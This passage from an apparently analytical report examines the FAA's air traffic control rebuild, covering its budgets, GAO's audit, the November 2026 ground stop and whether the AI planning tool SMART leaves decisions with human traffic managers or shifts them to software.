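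*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional controllers and a more realistic task. The researchers recruited 20 controllers in Toulouse and analyzed data from 17, after technical problems spoiled the rest. For eight minutes, the controllers handled heavy traffic with several automated tools, including one that slightly changed aircraft speeds to prevent conflicts. They then worked for eight minutes without the tools. For the last eight minutes, the researchers brought the tools back with faults, so the software sometimes marked a conflict as under control when it had done nothing about it.

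The study's main result is that brain-activity measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were more closely connected when controllers performed well than when they performed badly. This might eventually help a system detect that a controller is struggling. The study is weaker evidence on taking over, because the controllers went through the three phases in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. The performance score also combined ratings with how quickly controllers answered an on-screen question, instead of counting how many aircraft came too close to each other.

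These experiments mostly concern software that makes mistakes while the radar and radio still work. A controller may not notice such a mistake until it is almost too late. At Newark, controllers noticed the black screens immediately but had no working equipment to take over with. Better training could help with a missed conflict, but it would not have restored the Newark frequencies.

Training for outages is difficult too. Before the Chicago fire, the center met the FAA's requirement for annual contingency exercises, but these were mainly discussions around a table or fire drills for support staff. Officials said they could not safely switch off live equipment for practice. Facility staff wanted more realistic simulations, which the inspector general also recommended.

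### How many aircraft people can handle by hand

In an older report on automation, the National Academies concluded that some system failure is inevitable, however well engineers build and test the equipment. When a system fails, the number of aircraft in the air matters a great deal.

Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft without separation software and 25 with it. The software fails when 25 evenly spaced aircraft are in the sector, each taking ten minutes to cross. The radar and radio still work, and neighboring controllers immediately stop sending more aircraft. About 2.5 aircraft leave each minute, so the controller has more traffic than they can safely handle for four minutes, until the number falls to 15. If the neighbors take two minutes to stop the flow, the overload lasts six minutes.

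If the FAA did not want to limit the sector to 15 aircraft at all times, it could pay for a second program, written separately and running on different equipment, in the hope that the two would not fail together. NATS uses different software in the backups for its radar and radio systems, but it told the panel that the main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of developing and testing the extra software.

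A ground stop limits how much worse the problem can get, but it doesn't help aircraft already in the air. In Britain, four hours of stored flight data gave NATS time to reduce traffic before the data became too old. A controller taking over the job of keeping aircraft apart might have only a minute or two before the first pair came too close.

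## What the FAA's rebuild pays for

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) on 8 May 2025, ten days after the first Newark blackout and a day before the second. The program replaces the communications, surveillance, software and buildings that controllers depend on, and the FAA has promised to finish it by the end of 2028. It is the government's largest response to the failures, so its budget may show whether authority is shifting. New cables and radars don't change who makes decisions, but software that plans routes might.

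### A growing bill

Congress provided $12.5 billion in July 2025, which the administration called a down payment. In December the FAA chose Peraton, a Virginia defense contractor, as "prime integrator", the company that coordinates the other suppliers and gets the equipment installed. Shepardson (2026), in *US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms*, puts the contract at $1.5 billion.

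Peraton's contract gives it a fixed profit of 3%, and another 6% if it completes the plan on schedule and on budget, according to *The BNATCS State of Play*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight (Fischer, Inman and colleagues, 2026). The FAA can also hold back 3% for damages. If these rates apply to the whole $1.5 billion, meeting the targets would earn Peraton an extra $90 million, twice its fixed profit.

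When the FAA appointed Peraton, it said it would need another $20 billion. On 28 September 2026, a week after the Philadelphia facility failed again, it asked for $30 billion, according to FedScoop's *FAA asks Congress for $30B to finish air traffic control modernization* (2026). Duffy raised the request to $50.1 billion after the nationwide ground stop in November. About $10 billion of that would reportedly go to renovating passenger terminals, according to Rosenberg's *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Sen. Ted Cruz, a Republican who praised Duffy's spending so far, objected that terminals and "fancier shopping malls" are not a safety priority.

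The cost of the first phase is also uncertain. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 15 September 2026 that it would cost $16 billion, according to AVweb's *Bedford*, and that the FAA was covering the gap from its facilities and equipment budget. The FAA had earlier estimated $10.6 billion for installing the systems. Adding the $3.5 billion that Congress provided for buildings brings the total to $14.1 billion, almost $2 billion less than Bedford's figure. Part of the increase comes from telecommunications, which has risen from $4.75 billion to $5.91 billion.

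Less than two weeks after Bedford's testimony, Duffy said that work on the first $12.5 billion was on time and "under budget". He gave no details, and the claim is hard to reconcile with a first phase that costs $3.5 billion more than Congress provided.

### Most of the first phase carries data or displays it

Software that informs a controller is the lowest step on the scale of authority. Much of the rebuild falls below that step, because cables and radios only carry what other equipment or people produce. The planned quantities below come from the FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025). The installed figures are also the FAA's and are for June 2026, except those for network connections and surface awareness systems, which are for 1 September.

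| Item | Planned | Installed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | 5,170 | More than 64% of the old copper replaced | Carries data |
| Digital radios | 27,625 | More than 3,000 | Carries voice |
| Voice switches | 462 | More than 90 | Carries voice |
| Radars | 612 | At least one, in Putnam, Oklahoma | Informs |
| Airport surface radars | 44 | At least one, in San Diego | Informs |
| Surface awareness systems | 200 airports | 101 airports | Informs |
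| Flight data tools, including electronic flight strips | 89 airports | Electronic strips in 17 towers | Informs |
| New control facilities | One en route center and one TRACON | – | Houses staff and equipment |
| Common automation platform | One for many facilities | Awaiting money | Informs, and could recommend or act |

A voice switch connects a controller's headset to the right radio or telephone line. Surface awareness systems show tower controllers where aircraft are on the runways and taxiways. Electronic flight strips replace the paper strips controllers use to note each flight's details and instructions. These tools may make a controller faster or less likely to miss something, but the controller still decides what instructions to give.

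The $12.5 billion follows the same pattern. Telecommunications received 38% of it and radar 24%. Buildings received 28%, including $1.9 billion for new en route centers and $1 billion to renew and merge TRACONs. The remaining 10%, about $1.25 billion, went to smaller systems. So at least 38% of the money pays for carrying data and at least 24% for informing controllers. None of the large categories pays for software that recommends actions or takes them. Telecommunications costs have risen, so they now make up 56% of the $10.6 billion estimate for first-phase systems.

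So the money has paid for very little that could replace a controller. Better displays can still change how much traffic controllers handle. An air traffic manager in Indianapolis told the FAA that the surface awareness system helped her team move the heaviest runway traffic she had seen there, when the Indianapolis 500 coincided with a basketball playoff series. If a tower comes to depend on the display to handle that much traffic, its controllers will have more aircraft to deal with when the display fails.

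The FAA had replaced 35% of its copper by mid-December 2025 and more than 64% by September 2026. At that rate it would finish around July 2027, in line with Bedford's target of the third quarter. It is also installing voice switches and surface awareness systems quickly enough to meet the 2028 deadline.

Radio installation is further behind. The FAA had installed 148 radios by early December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Prime Integrator* (2025). It then installed about 425 a month until late June, and would need to almost double that rate to reach 27,625 by the end of 2028. Manufacturers can already make radios faster than crews can install them, so the FAA is preparing warehouse space in Oklahoma City for about 1,000. The rollout of electronic flight strips is even slower. They were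 in 13 towers in December, 17 in April and still 17 in June.

The radars are harder to judge. In January 2026 the FAA gave RTX and Indra contracts to replace up to 612 of them by June 2028. Replacing all 612 by then would require an average of about 21 a month from the date of the contracts, and a faster pace after a slow start.

### The common automation platform

For the second phase, the FAA plans new automation systems to track aircraft and optimize traffic, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). A platform shared by approach control and the en route centers would presumably replace both STARS and ERAM, including ERAM's conflict probe.

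Bedford has told Congress that the FAA wants to move computing from 350 facilities into a single cloud-based system. This could help in an outage like Newark's, because several sites could supply the same radar picture, as long as a working line still reached the controllers.

A common platform could also spread a fault more widely, as happened in 2023, when one flight plan stopped both the British program and its backup. Today a fault in STARS doesn't necessarily affect ERAM. With one platform, the FAA would have to test whether one piece of bad data could stop towers, approach control and en route centers at the same time.

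The FAA also wants to move away from manual handoffs, in which one controller passes responsibility for a flight to the next. If the software only transfers the flight's details, controllers will type less but still make the same decisions. If it also transfers responsibility without waiting for the next controller to accept, that controller can't refuse an aircraft when the sector is full, which would be a small shift of authority. The FAA hasn't made clear publicly which it intends.

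The larger change is in planning. At an April 2026 briefing, Bedford described building "digital twins", computer models of the national airspace based on more than 20 years of data. The FAA would feed in future airline schedules, find where flights would conflict, and adjust their paths before the planes left the gate. It could do this for as many as 55,000 flights a day. Bedford said earlier attempts had struggled because the technology was inadequate, and that better computing and AI now make this kind of planning practical.

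Suppose two flights would otherwise cross over Ohio at the same altitude and the same time. The planning software delays one by four minutes, leaving the controller no conflict to resolve. If this happened thousands of times a day, controllers would keep all their formal authority to separate aircraft but use it less often. They would also get less practice at resolving conflicts, a skill they would need if the software failed.

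Whether the software recommends these changes or makes them would depend on who approves the plan. Reviewing each of 55,000 daily flights for even one minute would take about 917 hours, or roughly 115 eight-hour shifts. People would more likely review a summary and look closely at a few exceptions. They could still reject the whole plan, but for most flights the software's choice would take effect unless somebody noticed a problem.

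Congress has not yet provided the money for all this. At the April briefing, Duffy repeatedly asked for it, saying that the FAA must introduce new software and new infrastructure together. The Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* also described the software portion as underfunded that month. GAO confirms that the second phase needs separate money, which the FAA puts at about $10.2 billion, excluding facilities. The FAA has no estimated start or completion date for that phase. In December 2026, Bedford was still urgently asking for $10 billion for items including a new software platform, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

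According to GAO, the end-2028 deadline applies only to the first phase, although the FAA promises a complete new system by then in its fact sheet. Duffy said in September that the core software could also be ready by the end of 2028 if Congress paid for it. That would be very fast for software that controllers rely on to keep aircraft apart, especially since the FAA has not said when the work will start.

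The controllers' union is among nearly 60 organizations supporting the Modern Skies Act, a bill that would authorize the common platform and cloud computing. The union's support suggests that controllers don't necessarily see the platform as a threat to their jobs, though they might disagree with the FAA about particular functions once they see the design.

So far, Congress has mostly paid for the parts of the rebuild that don't change who has authority. The budget is an imperfect guide to such changes, however, because software that advises people can cost much less than radars. The FAA began using SMART, its AI planning tool, with money from its existing facilities and equipment budget. The contract covering SMART and the system around it is worth up to $875 million over 12 years, about 7% of what Congress provided for the rebuild.

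### What GAO found

GAO reviewed BNATCS at the request of a House subcommittee and published its report on 14 September 2026. Its auditors examined the FAA's planning and progress records, compared the cost and schedule documents with established best practices, and interviewed officials. This method is good for judging how the FAA manages the program, but not how well the new equipment works.

GAO agrees that the old systems need replacing. After an outage shut down the national airspace in January 2023, the FAA assessed whether it could sustain each of its 138 air traffic control systems. It rated 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable, together 76% of the total, according to the GAO summary reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *GAO*. *FAA Modernization Faces Cost and Schedule Risks* (Arch Street, 2026) adds that 58 of the systems at risk have a critical effect on operations.

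The auditors' first criticism is that the FAA's cost figures are incomplete. A lifecycle estimate should include the cost of buying, installing and running a system for as long as the agency uses it. In June 2026 FAA officials gave GAO broad figures for each first-phase program but could not provide the analysis behind them. The figures left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's operating costs and the whole second phase. Congress could therefore approve the equipment without knowing what the FAA would need each year to keep it working.

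Their second criticism is that the first phase, which has 13 programs and 11,389 separate project schedules, has no master schedule linking them. As a result, the FAA is planning several installations at the same sites, generally without arranging them to limit the effect on controllers. Officials said they planned to fix this but could not say when.

A tower might be due for fiber, a voice switch and electronic flight strips. With separate schedules, three crews might arrive in successive months, and the controllers might have to adapt to new equipment each time. If the fiber crew is late, the voice switch crew may not learn that it can no longer start on its planned date. A master schedule would show that the voice switch depends on the fiber and let managers move both jobs to a quieter period.

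This matters more because the FAA is short of controllers, and learning a new system takes them away from directing traffic. The rebuild may eventually save controllers time, but it adds to their work while the FAA installs the equipment.

Shepardson reports that GAO considers the tower voice switches the riskiest replacement. The sites are large and control a lot of airspace, and the old and new switches have to work at the same time during the change. The FAA is installing the new switches quickly, which is encouraging for the deadline, but the number installed doesn't show how difficult the remaining sites are.

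GAO recommended a reliable lifecycle cost estimate for the whole program and a detailed master schedule for the first phase. The Department of Transportation partially agreed with both. The FAA replied that it was committed to best practices and that the project was "largely on plan", including more than 95% of specific tasks. That figure may be correct, but tasks can be on schedule and still conflict with other work at the same tower. GAO kept both recommendations unchanged.

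At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Duffy disputed the findings and promised to give lawmakers both documents that week, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Rosenberg describes the first as a more detailed cost breakdown. A breakdown of the FAA's planned purchases would help Congress, but it would answer GAO only if it also covered the cost of running the system.

### The case for going fast

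Duffy told the same hearing that the network was breaking and that he didn't have "the luxury of going slow". According to FAA figures, delays caused by equipment problems in 2025 were about 300% higher than the average for 2010 to 2024. GAO found that in May 2024, before BNATCS, the FAA's planned completion dates for replacing some especially worrying systems were at least 6 to 10 years away, and that four such systems had no investment planned.

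A slower program would not necessarily be safer or cheaper. NextGen, the FAA's previous modernization effort, began in 2003 and cost $36 billion. It achieved only 16% of its expected benefits, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*, which cites the Transportation Department's inspector general. The longer a program lasts, the longer technicians have to maintain the old equipment as well as the new. GAO calls faster modernization critical, though it warns that the FAA is "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty and potential disruptions".

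One of those disruptions, the nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026, came two months later. Bedford told Congress that it began with a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician working for L3Harris had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November without knowing that the main fiber line had a fault, and forced the change through. Messages then flooded a backup copper line and spread across the network. The instability reached 17 en route centers, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

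After this episode, the FAA can point to the copper, which could not handle the messages, and its critics can answer that the copper was working until someone tried to connect new equipment to it. Rep. Hank Johnson said he was worried that the FAA was beginning "to confuse speed with progress", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports.

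There is no clear evidence that the deadline caused the technician's mistake. Sen. Maria Cantwell noted that 68 earlier installations had gone ahead without incident, which suggests that the work was not generally reckless. But the FAA could require engineers to review any failed installation before a second attempt. This might take a few days, a delay that a program lasting more than three years can absorb. GAO's master schedule is also compatible with moving quickly, since managers who can see the whole program are less likely to send crews to a site before it is ready.

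The old equipment also has to keep working until the new system is in place. At the December hearing, Sen. Tammy Duckworth asked about President Trump's remark that he had told Duffy to spend "as little as you can" on the old equipment until then. Duffy said that Trump wanted to avoid half measures, and agreed that safety came before speed. Cutting maintenance too early would be a poor way to save money, because the old equipment may be controllers' only fallback during each changeover.

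Bedford said that Duffy decided to order the ground stop knowing how much trouble it would cause travelers and airlines, and that Duffy told the team to do what they needed to if they weren't completely sure the system was safe.

### How much of the plan came from Newark

The timing of the announcement suggests that the Newark outages influenced the rebuild. So does the FAA's decision to make telecommunications a top priority, since failed telecommunications lines blacked out the Philadelphia screens. But ten days is too short to design a national rebuild, and most of the known work had already begun or been planned.

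The FAA's fact sheet says that the $12.5 billion let it "accelerate existing efforts". The official in charge of voice switches said the FAA had installed more in six months than in the previous six years, so it had been installing them slowly since long before the blackouts. GAO reports that the FAA now plans to modernize its voice radios nine years earlier than it first planned. The FAA finished rating the 138 systems in 2023, before Newark's controllers moved to Philadelphia.

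Many of the items would not have helped Newark when its line failed. They include weather stations in Alaska and surface awareness systems that reduce the risk of runway collisions at 200 airports. The midair collision near Reagan National in January 2025 had already put pressure on the administration to act, so it is impossible to say how much of the money Congress would have provided without the blackouts.

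BNATCS is therefore largely a faster and better-funded version of older projects, with a single integrator and a political deadline. Newark probably affected the speed and funding more than the choice of equipment. The first phase fits the tools view well, since a crisis helped secure money for equipment that engineers already wanted, and controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft separated. It gives less support to the reliance view. Controller training gets only a small part of the $12.5 billion, although the FAA pays for hiring and salaries from other budgets.

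The second phase could be different. The administration increased its request after the failures of September and November 2026, and software that could plan most of the day's traffic is now a high priority. Some of the new money would go to towers, telecommunications and airports, so Congress could pay for those and delay the platform. Democrats will have the majority next year. Rick Larsen, who is in line to chair the House transportation committee, supports modernization but told Bedford that the FAA seemed to be asking for "a bigger bite than you can chew".

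## Does an AI planning tool take over the decision?

Congress has paid mostly for equipment that carries or displays data. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) goes further by recommending what to do. It comes closer to taking over a decision than any other tool in American air traffic control, although the decisions concern planning rather than keeping aircraft safely apart.

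According to The Air Current, Bedford led the project personally and brought in Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence to compete for it. On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced that the winner was Air Space Intelligence, a small Boston company that had built route-planning software for airlines. The $875 million contract covers two products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the main software at the Command Center, and SMART will use FMDS data to recommend changes to flights before they leave.

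### From 200 data streams to a recommendation

SMART starts by collecting about 200 streams of data, by the FAA's count, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, put the number at more than 200 in an NPR interview that KUNR republished, and mentioned turbulence, winds and runway closures. Staff previously had to gather much of this data from numerous screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

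The software then predicts where traffic will be. According to CAPA's *We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI* (2026), Bedford said in May 2026 that all three competitors had built computer models of the national airspace that showed how it works "at about a 96% confidence level". It is unclear what the figure measures. If the models were right about 96% of flights, they would be wrong about 2,200 of the 55,000 flights Bedford wants to plan each day, though many of those errors might be only a few minutes.

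Next, SMART looks for airports and stretches of airspace where the predicted traffic exceeds capacity, and proposes a remedy. At the launch, Bedford gave the example of several aircraft due to land at the same airport at overlapping times. SMART could suggest small changes to their routes so that they do not all arrive together, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Η FAA έθεσε σε λειτουργία σύστημα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It can also recommend different departure times.

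According to an FAA statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, FAA staff review every recommendation the tool makes, and local leaders at control facilities can "accept or pass on" its scheduling suggestions.

The FAA outlines all of these steps, most of them in *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet that calls the tool a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. Only the company has described how good the recommendations are meant to be. Buckendorf says the software works out the "most optimal flight path for every flight across the country", but the best plan for saving fuel may differ from the best plan for passengers with connections. Neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement explains how SMART balances the two.

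SMART's data on controller staffing matters for the drift view because it lets the tool plan around an understaffed shift much as it plans around a thunderstorm, by sending fewer flights through the affected area. This is sensible on any given day, but over several years it might make the shortage less visible to travelers and reduce the pressure to hire.

### One overloaded hour

Suppose that at 2 p.m. SMART predicts 36 arrivals at Reagan National between 5 and 6 p.m., but storms will allow only 30 landings. There is room for two more aircraft just before 5 and four more just after 6. The software proposes that two flights take shorter routes and land early, and that four due near the end of the hour leave 20 minutes late.

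An FAA traffic manager can refuse the proposal, but the storms will still come and there will be six flights too many. The manager then has to work out another plan, such as a ground delay program, or let aircraft circle, so refusing takes more work than accepting, even if nobody discourages it.

The local control facility's leaders can also decline the proposal. Here too, the overload would remain, and the Command Center could still use its existing powers to hold flights on the ground.

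The airline's position is less clear. In its fact sheet, the FAA says that it, the airlines and other operators will "identify and agree on" routes and departure times. An airline could then object that one of the four delayed flights carries 60 people with a tight connection, and offer to delay a different flight. But in the contract announcement, the FAA says Command Center managers will use FMDS to "adjust flight schedules and trajectories". If they can do that without the airline's agreement, the airline may be able to complain but not refuse. Neither document explains what happens if an airline refuses a change.

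The approach controller has no part in choosing departure times, but keeps authority over separation and can still turn, slow or hold any aircraft that arrives. If the prediction is wrong and all 36 turn up, the controller has to handle them. Ground delay programs already put controllers in this position, but SMART could make their workload depend more heavily on one set of predictions.

Suppose the forecast improves at 2:30 and the airport can take 33 arrivals, so only three flights need to move. The FAA says that SMART continuously updates its recommendations, but not whether somebody must approve each update. If the manager has to approve the new version, SMART is still an advisory tool. If the approval given at 2:10 also covers later versions, the software is changing departure times unless somebody stops it, which is one step further up the scale of authority. A small setting in the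 program could determine which of these happens without any change to the official description.

### From three airports to the whole country in 50 days

In June an FAA adviser said SMART would first be used in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. The FAA instead started on 21 September with Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three main airports around Washington. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* quotes Bedford as saying the agency was making "subtle trajectory changes" from that day, so staff were already acting on the tool's output.

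Officials had promised to go slowly. Duffy told travelers not to expect a different experience by Christmas, and TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reported that the company aimed to introduce its two products over one to two years. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the initial evaluation was to last 90 days. It would therefore have ended around 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART to all its en route centers on 10 November, after 50 days.

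The FAA may have good reasons for expanding the trial early. Evaluation can continue during an expansion, and a planning tool is more useful when it covers the whole country, because a flight to Washington may start in Denver. But the FAA cannot have based its decision on the full results, because the expansion comes 40 days before the trial is due to end.

The FAA has released few results so far. It says SMART has rerouted 180 flights and saved each about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*), for a total of 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. If the count covers the 50 days before the expansion, staff accepted fewer than four reroutes a day in a system that handles over 80,000 flights daily. The savings are the FAA's own estimate and depend on what would have happened to those flights without the reroutes. The figures also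 leave out any proposals that staff rejected.

### Beyer, the union and the FAA's replies

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it started. He objected to testing it in such a complex airspace, less than two years after the midair collision there. He also said he had learned that the FAA had not consulted controllers about the design or trained them to use it, and that controllers had been told it could adjust schedules and perhaps routes. His statement in Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, adds that airlines were reportedly "panicking" in private, a secondhand claim that is hard to check.

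Duffy called the criticism "complete stupidity" and said the software predicts weather so that people can make better decisions about flights. His reply addresses the fear that AI is directing aircraft but does not explain how the FAA tested the predictions.

Bedford was more successful. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that Beyer had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, however, Beyer helped lead a letter asking for a pause. In it, more than two dozen Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that they had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Beyer still wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified tests,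 according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

Some of the criticism fits SMART badly. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked GAO to audit the tool and worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to chatbots making up facts. SMART is a predictive tool, which Duffy has described as "dumb AI", and is more likely to be wrong about how fast a storm is moving or how many aircraft an airport can take. Such an error would mostly cause delays, though it could also send a controller more traffic than expected.

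The same group asked why the FAA had not started somewhere less congested. A reasonable answer is that a quiet region would produce few overloads, and so few recommendations to test. But the FAA could have run SMART for Washington for several months without acting on its recommendations, and compared them with what traffic managers did.

The controllers' union had no part in designing or testing SMART. It has been cautious, saying that new technology should "complement and not replace" controllers' experience and judgment, but it is not against a planning tool. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in April that controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". Leaving the union out was a missed opportunity, because controllers know, for example, which reroutes look harmless on a map but send aircraft into a sector that is difficult to work.

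In another letter on 24 November, two dozen House Democrats criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked the FAA to say by 30 November what data it had used to validate SMART. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. Ryan reports that the agency has ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion.

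If the retaliation reports are true, they are more worrying than the pace of the rollout, because people remain in charge only if staff are willing to say when the software is wrong.

### What would show that people no longer decide

Buckendorf says traffic managers "are the judge". The FAA's rules support this, since they let its staff refuse any recommendation. It is harder to tell whether staff can do so in practice, and four facts would help.

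| Fact | If people still decide | If the software decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Managers reject more proposals when the predictions are poor | They accept nearly all proposals, good or bad |
| Time to review | There is enough time to work out another plan | A decision is due within seconds or a few minutes |
| Reasons for refusal | Accepting and refusing take the same paperwork | Only those who refuse must explain themselves |
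| Changes per hour | Somebody can look at each one | Managers approve them in batches |

By late November 2026 the FAA had published none of these. The 180 reroutes are the changes that went ahead, and calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of changes proposed.

An acceptance rate alone would not show whether managers are using their judgment. Suppose SMART makes 100 recommendations, five of them bad, and managers reject five. The acceptance rate is 95% whether they reject the five bad ones, which would show very good judgment, or reject five at random, which would catch an average of 0.25 bad ones. To tell these cases apart, the FAA would have to review the day's traffic and check whether the rejected plans were worse. It could also include deliberately bad proposals in a training exercise and count how many the managers catch. Experiments on simpler tools suggest that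 even qualified controllers can miss a problem when the software is wrong about it.

The more flights are changed, the less time staff have to consider each change. At fewer than four changes a day, staff can easily review every reroute, so people probably do make these decisions at present. If SMART changed 1% of the country's flights, that would be about 800 a day, or 38 for each en route center if they were evenly spread, which is still manageable. At 10%, each center would have about 380 a day, or one every two and a half minutes over 16 busy hours. A manager could glance at each change but would have little time to consider alternatives, especially since storms would concentrate many of the changes in a few hours.

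Traffic managers also need a source of information separate from SMART to catch its mistakes. They can now compare SMART with the FAA's older traffic flow software. But FMDS will replace that software, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, and the same company is building both FMDS and SMART. Managers will then see a predicted overload and a proposed solution that rely on the same data. If the prediction is wrong, the solution may still look reasonable. The FAA could reduce this risk by keeping a separate forecast, even a crude one.

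Blame also influences the decision. Ryan reports that the October letter asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident. If managers have to answer for every delay after they reject a plan, but can blame the software when a plan they accepted goes wrong, they will soon learn to accept. The FAA could prevent this by reviewing bad outcomes the same way whether the manager accepted or rejected the plan.

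When a cockpit collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb and a controller has said to descend, aviation rules require the pilot to follow the system. Vincent Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, argues that the debate over SMART is three years too late, because the FAA has already approved an AI-assisted version of this system that takes authority from controllers in critical moments. Regulators deliberately gave the software that authority, for an emergency that lasts seconds and leaves no time for discussion. Nobody has proposed that SMART should outrank a manager, so any similar shift would probably come through habit and workload, and would be harder to notice.

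### What airlines report about the earlier tool

Air Space Intelligence's earlier product, Flyways, gives some idea of how people use this kind of software. Alaska Airlines adopted it in 2021. It suggests routes to the airline's dispatchers, who can try out different options before choosing one. Alaska says Flyways saves tens of thousands of hours of flying and about a million gallons of fuel a year (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

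These are the airline's own figures, and they are hard to reconcile. A million gallons over 20,000 hours is 50 gallons an hour, while the FAA's results for SMART imply about 480 gallons for each hour saved. Perhaps Alaska's hours cover several years and the gallons only one. The fuel saving is also modest for an airline with roughly 1,500 flights a day, at just under two gallons a flight. The software can still be worthwhile if it finds a better route for only a small share of flights.

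Bret Peyton, who manages operations control at Alaska Airlines, told Rose that it took a while to convince dispatchers that the tool was a decision-making aid, but that they came around fairly quickly once they saw results. This fits the tools view, whose supporters would expect good software to win people over, but it also fits the drift view, which starts with people trusting a reliable tool. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often dispatchers now reject a suggestion, and whether they reject the right ones.

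Buckendorf has called the switch to Flyways "a massive behavior change", because people who had spent 10 or 20 years working from static displays now make decisions using predictions. Those predictions make the software useful, but relying on them is also risky. A dispatcher can check a weather map by looking at the next one, but it is much harder to check a prediction of how hundreds of flights will interact three hours from now while there is still time to act on the result.

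Flyways is also an imperfect guide to SMART because their users have different jobs. A dispatcher using Flyways chooses a route for one airline's flight, and the FAA can still reject it. An FAA traffic manager using SMART makes decisions that affect competing airlines at once, so a mistake can spread further, and there may be nobody above the manager to catch it.

### Who sets the airlines' schedules?

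Airline schedulers may be the first to lose authority, since Bedford wants the FAA to manage scheduling itself. In May he called the present arrangement "a free for all" that the controller in a facility ultimately has to sort out, according to CAPA.

The planning Bedford describes would start months before a flight. Once the FAA had removed the conflicts from, say, the airlines' September schedules, it could also remove the padding, the extra minutes that airlines add to their published flight times to allow for delays. Bedford estimated that this would save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs. He gave this estimate four months before SMART went into use, and the first 180 flights, which saved 30 hours, are far too small a sample to test it.

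Today, the FAA intervenes mainly when there is too little capacity. It can delay a flight on the day of a storm, and at Newark it has limited how many flights airlines may schedule in an hour. SMART could make this control much more precise. Travel Tomorrow reports that Duffy has described merging the airlines' schedules with an FAA system so that flights can be moved to avoid delays. The agency could then go from capping the number of flights in an hour to suggesting that a particular 8:00 departure leave at 8:12.

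Bedford has a strong argument for some central control. Suppose ten flights are due to leave at 8:00, but the airport can handle only six in that quarter of an hour. Moving four flights would save everyone time, but each airline would prefer its rivals to move because passengers like the 8:00 flight. Voluntary agreement may therefore fail even when all the airlines accept the prediction. At Newark, the FAA had to issue an order as well as hold meetings.

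The argument against letting the tool decide is that airlines know things the FAA doesn't. A 12-minute change may be harmless for one flight but cause 40 missed connections on another. It can also leave a crew too close to its legal limit on working hours. Somebody must also decide which airline bears the inconvenience, and a program that minimizes total delay could keep putting it on the same small carrier because that carrier has fewer connecting passengers.

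Operators without regular schedules have a similar worry. At a business aviation convention in October, an official of their trade association asked Bedford whether SMART would accommodate on-demand flights or mainly benefit airlines. AVweb's *SMART Could Improve Business Aviation Access, Bedford Says* reports that he called it "a huge improvement" because these operators currently cannot see what access is available to them. Better information would help them plan, but it would not give a charter flight booked on the day the same claim to a busy hour as an airline flight the FAA had included in its plan weeks earlier.

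Airline leaders have been positive about SMART in public. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said it could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Delta's, Ed Bastian, said his airline was actively involved in developing it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Airlines have good reason to support the tool because fewer delays would save them money. They may also expect to keep a veto. Their response the first time the FAA wants to move a profitable flight against their wishes would be more informative than these statements.

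Moving the decision from airlines to the FAA would still leave it with people, so the move alone does not support the drift view. But it would remove a useful check on the software. An airline loses money when a recommendation is bad, and it has dispatchers who can spot the problem and object. An FAA manager with hundreds of flights to approve has less reason to examine any one of them. The check is already weaker than it appears at Delta and United, because they are also customers of Air Space Intelligence. If their software and the FAA's make the same mistake about a storm, the airline may accept a change because of the same error that led the FAA to propose it.

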